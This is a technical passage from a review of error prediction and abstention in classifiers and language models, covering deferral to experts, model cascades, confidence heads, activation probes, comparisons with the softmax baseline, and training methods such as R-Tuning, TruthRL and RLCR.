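All of these methods need a record of the expert's answers, which can go out of date. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) notes that much of the research assumes the same expert in training and in use. Even the same expert's accuracy can change, for example with fatigue. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) presents a method that tracks the expert's recent accuracy and adjusts deferral accordingly. Human-AI teams using it consistently outperformed those using standard learning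 to defer on image classification, chest X-rays and hate speech. The method may miss biases that depend on the content of earlier cases, such as the gambler's fallacy, in which a reviewer expects a run of similar cases to end.

### Cascades from small to large models

The expert can also be a larger model. In a cascade, a small model processes every input first, and the system passes only some inputs on to a larger one. Most cascades pass on an input when the small model's confidence falls below a threshold. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) worked out when this rule is good enough.

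If each call to the larger model counts as *c* errors, the optimal rule is to call it when its chance of being right exceeds the small model's by more than *c*. A confidence threshold uses only the small model's chance of being right. It can match the optimal rule if the larger model's advantage always shrinks as that chance rises. This holds, for example, if the larger model is equally likely to be right on every input.

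Deferring based on a confidence threshold fails if the larger model is a specialist. Suppose the larger model recognises only dogs reliably. For a photograph of a teapot, the small model has a 40% chance of being right and the larger one 10%. For a terrier, the chances are 60% and 90%. The threshold sends the teapot to the larger model first because the small model is less confident about it. This lowers the chance of a right answer by 30 points, whereas sending the terrier would have raised it by 30.

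Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a separate deferral rule for such situations. It is a small neural network that reads all the small model's class probabilities. Its training target is +1 if only the larger model is right, −1 if only the small model is right, and 0 if they are both right or both wrong. They compared it with a threshold in three settings:

- The larger model had trained on all the dog photographs in ImageNet but on few others. The trained rule was more accurate, especially when the system could defer only a few images.
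- Some categories had random labels. The threshold wasted calls on these images, where the larger model did no better than the small one.
- Some categories were rare in training but not in testing. The larger model coped better with them, and the trained rule learned to send it those images.

When the larger model had trained on all of ImageNet, the threshold was about as good as any trained rule. Jitkrittum and colleagues explain that if the larger model's probabilities are close to the true posteriors, predicting its confidence amounts to estimating those posteriors, which the small model already does. A trained rule can also make results worse. In one test, where the dog specialist had trained on 8% of the non-dog photographs, the rule fitted its training images closely but failed on new ones.

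Developers now use similar rules to divide questions between language models. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) describes a widely used router that learns from people's preferences between two models' answers. It sends a question to the larger model if the predicted chance that people would prefer that model's answer is high enough. But according to *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), several sophisticated routers did not consistently outperform simple baselines on a large benchmark published the same year. The analysis of cascades would predict this if the larger model is a generalist, though many routers, unlike cascades, choose a model before any has answered.

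### A judgement about someone else

Many deferral rules do not use the predictor's internal state. *Learning To Help* (Wu and Sarwate, 2024) presents one for old devices whose built-in classifier nobody can update. A small network decides from the input whether to send it to a server. This happens before the device's own classifier runs, which saves energy but means the classifier has no internal state to use yet. Jitkrittum and colleagues' rule uses the small model's output probabilities. Mozannar and Sontag's "defer" output uses the same internal activations as the class outputs, but they got identical results with a separate deferral network that received only the image.

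Unlike Chow's rejector, these rules are trained with information about who gets which cases right. In the one-vs-all system, the eleventh classifier learns from labels that record whether the clerk got each training digit right, so it evaluates the clerk's answers. The machine's own reliability enters only when the system compares the eleventh classifier's estimate with the highest digit score. Even an accurate estimate of the clerk's reliability is not a higher-order state, because the clerk is not part of the machine.

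A cascade is a harder case, because both models belong to the same system. Wu and Sarwate's network learns partly from the local classifier's mistakes, and so does Jitkrittum and colleagues' rule. But the rule's training target is 0 whether both models get an image right or both get it wrong, so it learns where the larger model would help, not whether the small model is right. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) goes further and does not estimate answer quality at all. It uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, to train a policy that chooses the next language model and decides when to stop.

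All these designs use the result mainly to determine who answers. Suppose the postal service replaces its experienced clerk with a novice, and an engineer retrains only the eleventh classifier, on the novice's readings. The machine may now read the mark with a posterior of 0.90 itself, though it used to hand that mark over, even though the ink, the activations that represent the digit and the ten digit scores have not changed.

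## Confidence heads and probes trained to predict errors

In the one-vs-all system, the eleventh classifier learned from marks on the clerk's answers. An engineer can train a similar component on the machine's own answers, which is how Machine B got its small network. A confidence head is a component of this kind, added to a network as an extra output that reads the network's internal activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations of a finished model without changing the model. Of the designs so far, confidence heads and probes come closest to one system judging another.

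### Buying hints

In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) trained an early confidence head without confidence labels. They compare training to an exam in which students may ask for hints but lose a few points for each. A sensible student asks only when unsure, so the number of hints indicates the student's confidence.

Their network has two outputs side by side, the class probabilities *p* and a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. During training, the loss uses a mixture of the network's answer and the correct one:

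*p*′ = *c p* + (1 − *c*) *y*

Here *y* is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. At *c* = 1, *p*′ is the network's own prediction, and at *c* = 0 it is the true label. The loss is −log *p*′ for the true class, plus a penalty of −λ log *c* for using the hint.

Suppose λ is 0.25 and the network gives the wet 4 a probability of 0.55 for its true class. Without a hint, the loss is 0.60. The best choice is *c* = 0.44, which raises the mixture to 0.80 and lowers the loss to 0.43, including the penalty for the hint. In general, if the true class has probability *p*, the best *c* is λ/((1 + λ)(1 − *p*)), or 1 if that is smaller. When λ is 0.25, the best *c* is 1, meaning no hint, once *p* reaches 0.8, and below that *c* falls as *p* falls. But the network has to set *c* from the image alone, before the label enters the loss, so it has to learn which images it is likely to get wrong.

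Without adjustments, the method tends to fail. During training, *c* often drifts to 1 for every image, so DeVries and Taylor continually adjust λ to keep the total penalty for hints near a fixed target. The network may also rely on hints instead of learning difficult boundaries, so they offer hints only half the time. As with SelectiveNet's selection head, once the network has memorised its training images, it makes too few errors to train *c*, so they crop, flip and partly mask the images to keep them difficult.

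The main test of the learned confidence score, *c*, was novelty rejection. A network trained on CIFAR-10 was also shown photographs from other collections. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar images, softmax response accepted 41.6% of the unfamiliar ones, while learned confidence accepted 19.2%. For another type of network, the improvement was smaller, from 40.9% to 28.9%. These large gains do not establish that *c* can identify the network's mistakes on familiar images.

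### ConfidNet

In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) train a classifier in the usual way, freeze it, and then attach five new layers to predict its mistakes. These layers, called ConfidNet, take the activations just before the classifier's output as input and return one number between 0 and 1.

ConfidNet's output should match the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. Suppose the classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, and the second class is true. The classifier answers with the first class, so its softmax response is 0.55, but ConfidNet's target is 0.40. If the first class were true, both would be 0.55. The target differs from the softmax response only on errors, where it is lower. The answer must be right if the target is above 0.5, and wrong if the target is below 1 divided by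 the number of classes.

ConfidNet uses a classifier's activations to estimate the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class. It has to estimate this target because the true class is unknown when the system is in use. It is trained to minimise the squared difference between its output and the target on the training images.

If the classifier's probabilities are the true posteriors, training on this target would make ConfidNet rank answers worse than the softmax response does. Among images that get 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, the target is 0.55 in 55% of cases, 0.40 in 40% and 0.05 in 5%, and the prediction that minimizes squared error is the average, 0.465. Likewise, ConfidNet should return 0.505 for the smudge with 0.55 on 4 and 0.45 on 9, and 0.38 for the one with 0.60 on 4 and 0.05 on each of eight other digits. Like an entropy score, it would reject the second smudge first, even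 though the classifier is more likely to be right about that one.

ConfidNet can help when the classifier is imperfect. Suppose the classifier gives both clean 7s and a certain kind of blotted 4 a top probability of 0.95, but gets only half of those 4s right. The softmax response cannot separate the two groups, but ConfidNet can if the classifier's activations differ between them.

The results below compare ConfidNet with the softmax response of the same classifier. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 categories, and CamVid contains road scenes in which the network classifies every pixel. AUROC is the chance that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The last two columns give the average share of errors among the answers flagged as least confident.

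| Test set | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, ConfidNet | Error precision, softmax | Error precision, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simplest network | 0.971 | 0.978 | 0.377 | 0.574 |
| SVHN | 0.932 | 0.934 | 0.482 | 0.507 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.915 | 0.921 | 0.454 | 0.499 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.863 | 0.720 | 0.737 |
| CamVid | 0.844 | 0.850 | 0.485 | 0.505 |

ConfidNet does better in every row. Both scores rate the same answers, so a better classifier cannot explain the gains, as it could in the comparisons of SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers. The gains are small, except in error precision on MNIST.

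Corbière and colleagues also trained the new layers on labels that recorded only whether the classifier was right or wrong. On CIFAR-10 this gave an error precision of 0.480, between the softmax response and the full method. They attribute this to a good classifier making few errors to learn from, whereas the probability of the true class carries some information about every image. The shortage of errors also affects the choice of training images. When they set aside 10% of the images for training ConfidNet, its error precision on MNIST fell from 0.573 to 0.334, below that of the softmax response. CIFAR-100 was the exception, with a tiny improvement. There the classifier was right on 96% of its training images but only 66% of the held-out ones, so the held-out images provided plenty of errors to learn from.

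In a last step, Corbière and colleagues copy the classifier's image-processing layers and fine-tune the copy to improve the confidence estimate. This raised the error precision from 0.727 to 0.737 on CIFAR-100. But the finished ConfidNet no longer uses the classifier's activations, because it processes the image with its own fine-tuned layers.

### Calibrators, P(IK) and P(True)

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a random forest, the calibrator, to predict whether a system had correctly answered a question about a passage of text. The calibrator uses the system's five highest output probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer, but not the system's internal activations. The system was trained on Wikipedia passages, and half of the test questions came from other sources. To prepare the calibrator for this shift, they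 trained it partly on questions from one outside source and tested it on others. At 80% accuracy, the system could answer 56% of questions using the calibrator and 48% using its own top probability.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) studied two further designs, which language models that write free text made possible. P(IK), for "I know", uses an extra output head to estimate, before the model answers a question, the probability that it will answer correctly. To get the training labels, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and marked them. If 20 are right, the head should return about two thirds. P(True) needs no new head. The model reads a question with an answer it has proposed and judges whether the answer is true or false. The probability it gives to "true" is the confidence estimate.

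P(IK) partly generalized to new kinds of question, although its probabilities there were often too high or too low. It also rose when the prompt included a document containing the answer or a hint for a mathematics problem, so it was not just a fixed estimate of how hard the question looked. P(True) worked better when the model could compare several of its own sampled answers before judging one.

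The P(IK) head takes as input the model's activations just before it answers. For P(True), the model reads its own answer as text and estimates the probability that the answer is true. It would process the same words in the same way if another model had written them.

### Probes for correctness

Orgad, Toker and colleagues compared such methods on four small language models and ten datasets in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024). Their probes are linear, meaning that each one computes a weighted sum of the model's activations. How well a probe worked depended heavily on which word it read. In a reply like "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the signal was strongest at "Hartford", the answer itself. Earlier probes had usually read the last word of the reply or of the question.

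These are AUROCs for one of the models, Mistral-7b-Instruct. Winobias tests whether a model correctly identifies whom a pronoun refers to when stereotypes about occupations may point to the wrong person.

| Method | TriviaQA | Winobias | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest raw score of any word in the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| P(True) | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
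| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

With Llama 3, the probe's lead over the raw scores on trivia was smaller (0.83 against 0.79). On Winobias, P(True) did worse than guessing for Mistral, while a probe reached 0.82 before the model generated any text. That probe could not have been checking an answer, because there was none yet. It may have learned to recognise the kind of sentence the model tends to get wrong, just as Machine B's network may have learned to recognise blots.

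Orgad and colleagues applied probes to different answers to the same question, a check similar to the one proposed for Machine B with equally blotted images. The probes could still tell right answers from wrong ones, which the difficulty of the question cannot explain. Sometimes they identified the right answer even though the model usually gave a wrong one. But a probe applied to the answer "Hartford" may be detecting a fact about Connecticut, that Hartford is its capital, rather than whether the model's own processing was reliable. That explanation would also have to be ruled out.

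*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) addresses a simpler confound, prompt length. Its probe uses the activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether a model's first attempt at a programming task will pass the tests. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.881 on 444 tasks. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, so the paper also describes a version that first removes whatever length can explain linearly. The probe could still be using other signs of a hard task, such as its subject.

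Probes trained on one task have had mixed results on others, so it is unclear whether models have one general signal that an answer is right. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, and were better predictors than the confidence the models stated in words. Orgad and colleagues found that probes also transferred between tasks that need similar skills. When the skills differed, as between recalling facts and judging the sentiment of a film review, the probes did no better than the models' output scores, and sometimes worse.

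*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that the directions in activation space that separate right from wrong answers differ from task to task. It also reviews earlier failures, including one in which probes for true and false statements lost about 20% of their accuracy when researchers merely added negations.

Long reasoning also makes errors harder for linear probes to predict. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested the open model GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting, where a linear probe on the prompt's activations predicted whether the majority of five answers would be right with an AUROC of only 0.64. A small neural network reading the same activations reached 0.76, so the linear probe was missing some of the lost signal, but the network was worse at predicting the exact success rate. Failure to transfer is therefore weaker evidence against a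 general signal than it seems, since such a signal might exist in a form that these probes cannot read. The successful transfers support a signal shared among factual questions.

### Networks that bet on another network

Well before most of this work, consciousness researchers connected an evaluator to a predictor to model post-decision wagering, an experiment in which people give an answer and then bet a high or low stake on it. Someone who answers well but bets badly seems to have knowledge without being aware of it.

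Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali argued in *Consciousness and Metarepresentation* (2007) that what a neural network learns is knowledge in the network but not for the network, because the network can use it only to perform its task. They therefore fed the states of a first network, which had learned a simple sorting task, into a second network. In one simulation, the second network learned to reproduce those states. In another, it learned to use them to place a high or low wager on the first network's answer.

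The second network can win most of its bets without being able to tell the first network's right answers from its wrong ones. Early in training, the first network gets most patterns wrong, so always betting low wins most of the time. A second network that does this has learned only how good the first network is overall.

In *Know Thyself* (2010), Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans simulated three human experiments. One involved a patient with blindsight, who could often tell whether a stimulus was present in the blind field but failed to bet high on many correct answers. In another, volunteers studied strings of letters that followed hidden rules, then were better at sorting new strings than at betting on their choices. In the third, a card game, players began choosing the better decks before they began betting high on them. In these simulations, the second network received a comparison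 of the first network's input and output. The networks' answers and bets fitted the human data well.

The good fit shows that a separate evaluator with poor information is enough to produce accurate answers with badly placed bets, but not that people have such an evaluator. In Fleming and Daw's terms, a first-order system with only one signal could show the same pattern if its threshold for a high bet were too strict, as it may be in a person who dislikes risk.

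### How often evaluators beat the softmax response

Most new confidence scores beat the softmax response in the paper that introduces them. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) tested many of these scores under the same conditions, including data shifts such as blurred images, unfamiliar subtypes and new classes. They noted that nobody had compared ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers and hint-based confidence with one another, although they are closely related.

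The next table gives part of their results, for test images that resemble the training images. The numbers are areas under the risk-coverage curve, multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better. iWildCam has photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras, and CAMELYON-17 has images of tissue samples that may contain cancer. The second column is for class probabilities averaged over 50 runs with Monte Carlo dropout.

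| Test set | Softmax response | Softmax response with dropout | ConfidNet | Hint-based confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 95.8 |
| CAMELYON-17 | 10.1 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 33.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| SVHN | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 7.3 |

ConfidNet did best on the images of tissue samples and very badly on the images of wild animals. Across the whole benchmark, none of the published methods consistently beat the softmax baselines, though some were better at detecting new classes.

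Part of this result arises because the measure depends on accuracy as well as ranking, and dropout made the predictor more accurate. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet ranked answers better than the dropout baseline, as originally reported, but the baseline made fewer errors and is the better choice for practical use there. ConfidNet's better ranking is more relevant to whether an evaluator picks up information that the softmax response misses.

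Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding had put the softmax response at a disadvantage in comparisons with other confidence scores. A very confident network produces many probabilities so close to 1 that the usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to exactly 1, and the system can no longer rank those answers. For a modern image network on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC of the softmax response from 0.859 to 0.949. Comparing a confidence head with the rounded version would therefore overstate the head's relative performance by nine points.

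Other tests support the main finding. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found no advanced score that consistently beat the softmax response across its medical datasets. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) found that many popular methods for calibration and for detecting unfamiliar inputs made it harder to predict errors. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (October 2026) reviewed the research and still concluded that elaborate scores rarely outperform simple ones based on a network's ordinary output.

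This evidence comes almost entirely from image classifiers, which produce one probability per class. A language model's answer consists of many words, and the probability of each word also reflects choices of phrasing. Simple output scores are weaker for language models, which leaves more room for gains like those Orgad and colleagues found.

### Where a threshold ends and an evaluator begins

The softmax response comes from the same activations that a confidence head takes as input. An image classifier's last layer computes a weighted sum of these activations, *h*, for each class and turns the sums into probabilities. Any information in the softmax response is therefore already in *h*, and a confidence head can only compute another function of *h*.

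Training the head on whether each answer was right or wrong does not necessarily give it a new target either. As in Chow's rule, the probability that the answer "4" is right is the posterior probability of a 4, here given *h*, and the classifier's output for 4 was already trained to estimate it. If the last layer had learned the true posteriors, a head trained this way would reproduce the softmax response.

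Temperature scaling makes the boundary even harder to draw. It divides every logit by the temperature, a single number that an engineer chooses so that the resulting probabilities fit held-out labels. It uses the predictor's state, learns from cases with known answers, and returns a confidence without changing the answers. By that description it is a trained evaluator with one parameter. With more than two classes, it can change how the answers rank by confidence, as in the earlier example where multiplying every logit by five put a different image on top. Rabanser and Papernot confirm that this reordering can bring a small improvement. Corbière and colleagues write that temperature scaling does not affect the ranking, but this is true only for two classes.

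From there, the number of parameters can grow without any obvious break. Per-class thresholds have one parameter per class, a linear probe has one for each activation it reads, and the finished ConfidNet has a whole image network of its own. Any parameter count chosen as the point where judging starts would be arbitrary. A better question is whether the added part uses information that the softmax response doesn't, is trained on a different target, or only computes a different function of the same activations.

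Adding another function alone seems to help little, as with temperature scaling. Similarly, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), a later paper on ConfidNet, reports that making the confidence head deeper did not improve it.

Activations can help predict errors, but most of the useful information in them is already in the softmax response. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* examined a network with 768 activations in its last hidden layer. For any given image, small changes in the activations affect the softmax response in only one of 768 directions. The paper measured how unusual an image's activations were, compared with those of either all training images or only those in its predicted class. Used alone, the comparison with the predicted class predicted errors better, by 5.6 points of AUROC. Combining each measure with the softmax response shrank the difference to about 0.2 points,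 because the softmax response already contained most of the same information. Measuring unusualness in directions that vary little among the training images still helped. Adding this measure to the softmax response predicted errors at least as well as the softmax response alone in 382 of 385 tests with altered or unfamiliar images, though for the best network the average AUROC rose only from 0.854 to 0.855.

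The gain was larger for networks whose softmax response ranked answers poorly. Rabanser and Papernot's theory implies the same pattern. They propose training an evaluator, a second model that predicts the first model's errors. If the evaluator ranks answers no better than the first model's own confidence, that confidence is already close to the best possible ranking. An evaluator that does better is therefore a sign of faults in the first model's probabilities, and a system without such faults could contain an evaluator that never improves a decision.

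*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) trains a small classifier on a language model's last activations to predict whether the model would give the same answer if asked again. Unlike the correctness labels used to train other heads, which also depend on the world, this target depends only on what the model would do, so no one has to know the right answer. Agreement often goes with correctness, but a model that always makes the same mistake will get a high score.

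The designs in this section answer the first two of the three questions as follows:

| Design | What it reads | What it learned to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Hint-based confidence | The predictor's activations | Which images are worth a hint |
| ConfidNet, first stage | The predictor's activations | The probability given to the true class |
| ConfidNet, finished | The image, through its own layers | The same |
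| Kamath and colleagues' calibrator | Output probabilities and text lengths | Whether the answer is right |
| P(IK) head | Activations after the question | The share of sampled answers that are right |
| P(True) | The question and the answer, as text | Nothing beyond the model's general training |
| Correctness probe | Activations at a chosen word | Whether the answer is right |
| Wagering network of 2010 | A comparison of the first network's input and output | Whether the answer is right |

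An evaluator more closely linked to the predictor does not always perform better. The finished ConfidNet outperforms its first stage, even though it no longer has access to the classifier's activations. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) compared separate probes and adapters with retraining the whole language model to judge, before answering, whether it can solve a problem. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the separate evaluators scored 0.62 to 0.73 in mathematics and the best retrained models scored 0.84 to 0.85. The retrained models use the same weights to solve the problem and assess it, so they have no separate evaluator.

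On the third question, nearly all of these designs use the estimate only to rank answers, withhold them or place a bet. Hint-based confidence does affect the predictor's learning, but the hints stop when training ends. None of the designs returns its estimate to the predictor while it is still working on the case. Probes are even further removed, because researchers add them from outside and the model runs without them. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about errors, but not whether anything in the model uses it.

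## Language models trained to say they do not know

A probe can detect signs of error in a language model's activations, but it does not change what the model writes. Developers can add abstention in two ways. In selective answering, the model answers every question, but the user sees only the answers whose confidence score passes a threshold. In abstention training, the model learns to write "I don't know" in place of an answer, so there is no separate rejector.

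### Confidence scores for text

The simplest score for selective answering is the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and a language model gives each one a probability. If the model writes "Hartford" as two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, the score is −0.31, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 0.73 per token.

The probability a model assigns to its answer takes almost no computation to obtain, but it depends on wording as well as meaning. A model that is equally likely to write "Hartford" and "The city of Hartford" splits its probability between them, although both are right. When a model reasons before answering, the reasoning usually determines the answer before the final line, so the tokens in that line get high probabilities even if the reasoning was shaky.

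Semantic entropy, which Dong and Shinnou used for their certificates, deals with the wording problem by grouping sampled answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group only if each implies the other. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the entropy is −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ. If eight of ten answers mean Hartford and two mean New Haven, the entropy is 0.50. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. The method must generate ten extra answers to each question and, like any measure of agreement, it misses mistakes that the model makes every time. It also gives one score per question, so the entropy would be 0.50 whether the model's final answer was "Hartford" or "New Haven".

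### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They trace such errors to pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer one from the others. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they predict that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

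Later training could teach the model to abstain on these questions, but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess with some chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded this way.

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs *k*. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) from giving it, which is positive when

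*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer when its confidence is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) Under right-or-wrong grading, the penalty *k* is 0, so the model should always answer.

This is Chow's rule with the scale shifted. Compared with a right answer, abstaining loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + *k*, so abstaining is *t* = 1/(1 + *k*) times as bad as an error. Chow's threshold of 1 − *t* is then *k*/(1 + *k*).

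Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in each question's instructions, in the benchmarks developers already use. A single model could then do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, which model scores best depends on the size of the penalty, with higher penalties favoring models that answer less readily.

The argument explains persistent guessing only if developers train models with rewards like these. Experiments with different rewards can at least test whether such training has the predicted effect.

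### Training on "I don't know"

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) used ordinary supervised training in *R-Tuning*, an early method. They had a model answer each training question once and compared its answers with the correct ones. They then trained it on the correct answers, each followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. In use, the model answers first and then says whether it is sure. In a variant, they replaced the correct answer to each missed question with a phrase such as "The answer is unknown", so that the model would learn to abstain outright.

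On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with this variant answered 44% of questions on familiar topics and got 87% of those right. The same model trained to answer everything got 67% of all the questions right, but it might also have reached 87% if scored only on the 44% it was most confident about.

The main version of R-Tuning allows a fairer test because it ranks answers by confidence. Its average precision, which averages accuracy over many thresholds, was 94.4% on familiar topics, compared with 94.0% for ordinary training. On unfamiliar topics it was 77.3%, compared with 64.1%, but the smaller 7-billion-parameter model did worse with R-Tuning (74.6%) than with ordinary training (78.1%). Models trained with R-Tuning refused 87% to 99% of questions with no valid answer, while the original models refused 2% to 28%. These test sets contained only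 such questions, so a model that refused every question would have scored 100%.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning instead. The model writes several responses to each question, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. A right answer earns +1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. The penalty *k* is 1, so the model should ideally answer whenever its confidence is above 50%.

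The training algorithm compares each response's reward with the average for the same question. Suppose one of five responses is right, one is "I don't know" and three are wrong. The average reward is −0.4, so abstaining does better than average and becomes more likely. If three were right and one wrong, the average would be +0.4 and abstaining would become less likely. The model can therefore learn which questions to decline without anyone labelling them in advance.

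For comparison, Wei and colleagues trained a model with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for any other response. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B answering factual questions from the CRAG dataset without access to documents. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% | 52.6% |
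| "I don't know" labels | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% | 60.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% | 57.2% |
| TruthRL | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 29.6% |

The right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention, as expected from the incentive argument. With TruthRL, the model gave slightly fewer right answers and far fewer wrong ones. The model trained on labels abstained often but made more errors among its answers than the untrained one. One possible reason is that Wei and colleagues labeled a question "I don't know" only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong, so a question the model got right once in 256 attempts still counted as known.

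### Rewards for stated confidence

A model can also learn to state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to reason, give an answer, and then state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), gives a reward of

*a* − (*q* − *a*)²

where *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating a confidence of 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, 0.9 earns 0.27, and 1 earns 0.20. In general the best confidence to state is the true probability *p*, and the average reward is then *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

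Not every reward for honest confidence has this second property. If the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome replaced the squared term, an answer with a 30% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 30% would earn −0.31 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0, so the model would do better by giving the wrong answer.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs before training. The table compares RLCR with several ways of getting a confidence score from a model trained only to answer correctly. The gap is the average difference between confidence and observed accuracy.

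| Source of confidence | AUROC, HotpotQA | Gap, HotpotQA | AUROC, six other sets | Gap, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model, without RLCR | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Second language model trained as a judge | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Stated by the model, with RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

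RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA only slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%, and its probabilities were a little more realistic than those of the second language model. Token probability ranked the answers slightly better than RLCR did, although it was extremely overconfident. An engineer who sets a threshold from labelled cases needs only the ranking, so would have had no reason to prefer RLCR on that data set. On the other six sets RLCR ranked answers best, but its confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average. Damani and colleagues suggest several reasons why RLCR generalized better to these sets, including that the same model solves the problem and judges the solution.

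RLCR does not make the model abstain. The model learns to estimate its confidence, and an engineer can still choose the threshold.

### Comparing the methods at the same coverage

A model that answers fewer questions usually makes fewer mistakes, even if it chooses badly which ones to leave unanswered. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares systems at matched coverage. If an abstention-trained model answers 73% of questions, the paper sets the selective system's threshold so that it also answers 73%, then compares their error rates on the questions each one answered.

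Abstention training can lower the error rate among answered questions, called the selective risk, by withholding wrong answers and by correcting them. Suppose a starting model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and abstention training produces a model that answers 700. The starting model got 240 of the 300 withheld questions wrong. Among the 700 answers, training corrected 60 mistakes and introduced 20 new ones. This leaves 400 − 240 − 40 = 120 errors, a selective risk of 17.1%. A threshold on the starting model could also withhold 300 questions, including 240 that the model got wrong, but it would leave 160 errors, or 22.9%, because it cannot correct answers.

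In general, if the starting model's error rate is *r*₀ and coverage is φ, selective risk is

*R* = *r*₀/φ − *A* − *D*(1 − φ)/φ

The answering ability *A* is the net number of corrected answers divided by the number of answers given, here 40/700. The distinguishing ability *D*, also called rejection precision, is the share of the questions the trained model declined to answer that the starting model got wrong, here 240/300. *D* uses the starting model's answers because the trained model gave none to these questions.

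Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, using three open models and three sets of factual questions. These are averages over the nine combinations:

| Method | Rejection precision | Answering ability |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on token log-probability | 59.47% | 0 |
| Threshold on P(True) | 74.84% | 0 |
| Threshold on semantic entropy | 84.64% | 0 |
| TruthRL | 84.29% | 5.07% |

The zeros are true by definition, apart from tiny variations between runs. TruthRL was much better than token log-probability at selecting which answers to withhold, but no better than semantic entropy. The rest of its advantage came from better answers. Feng and colleagues had found a similar result for image classifiers.

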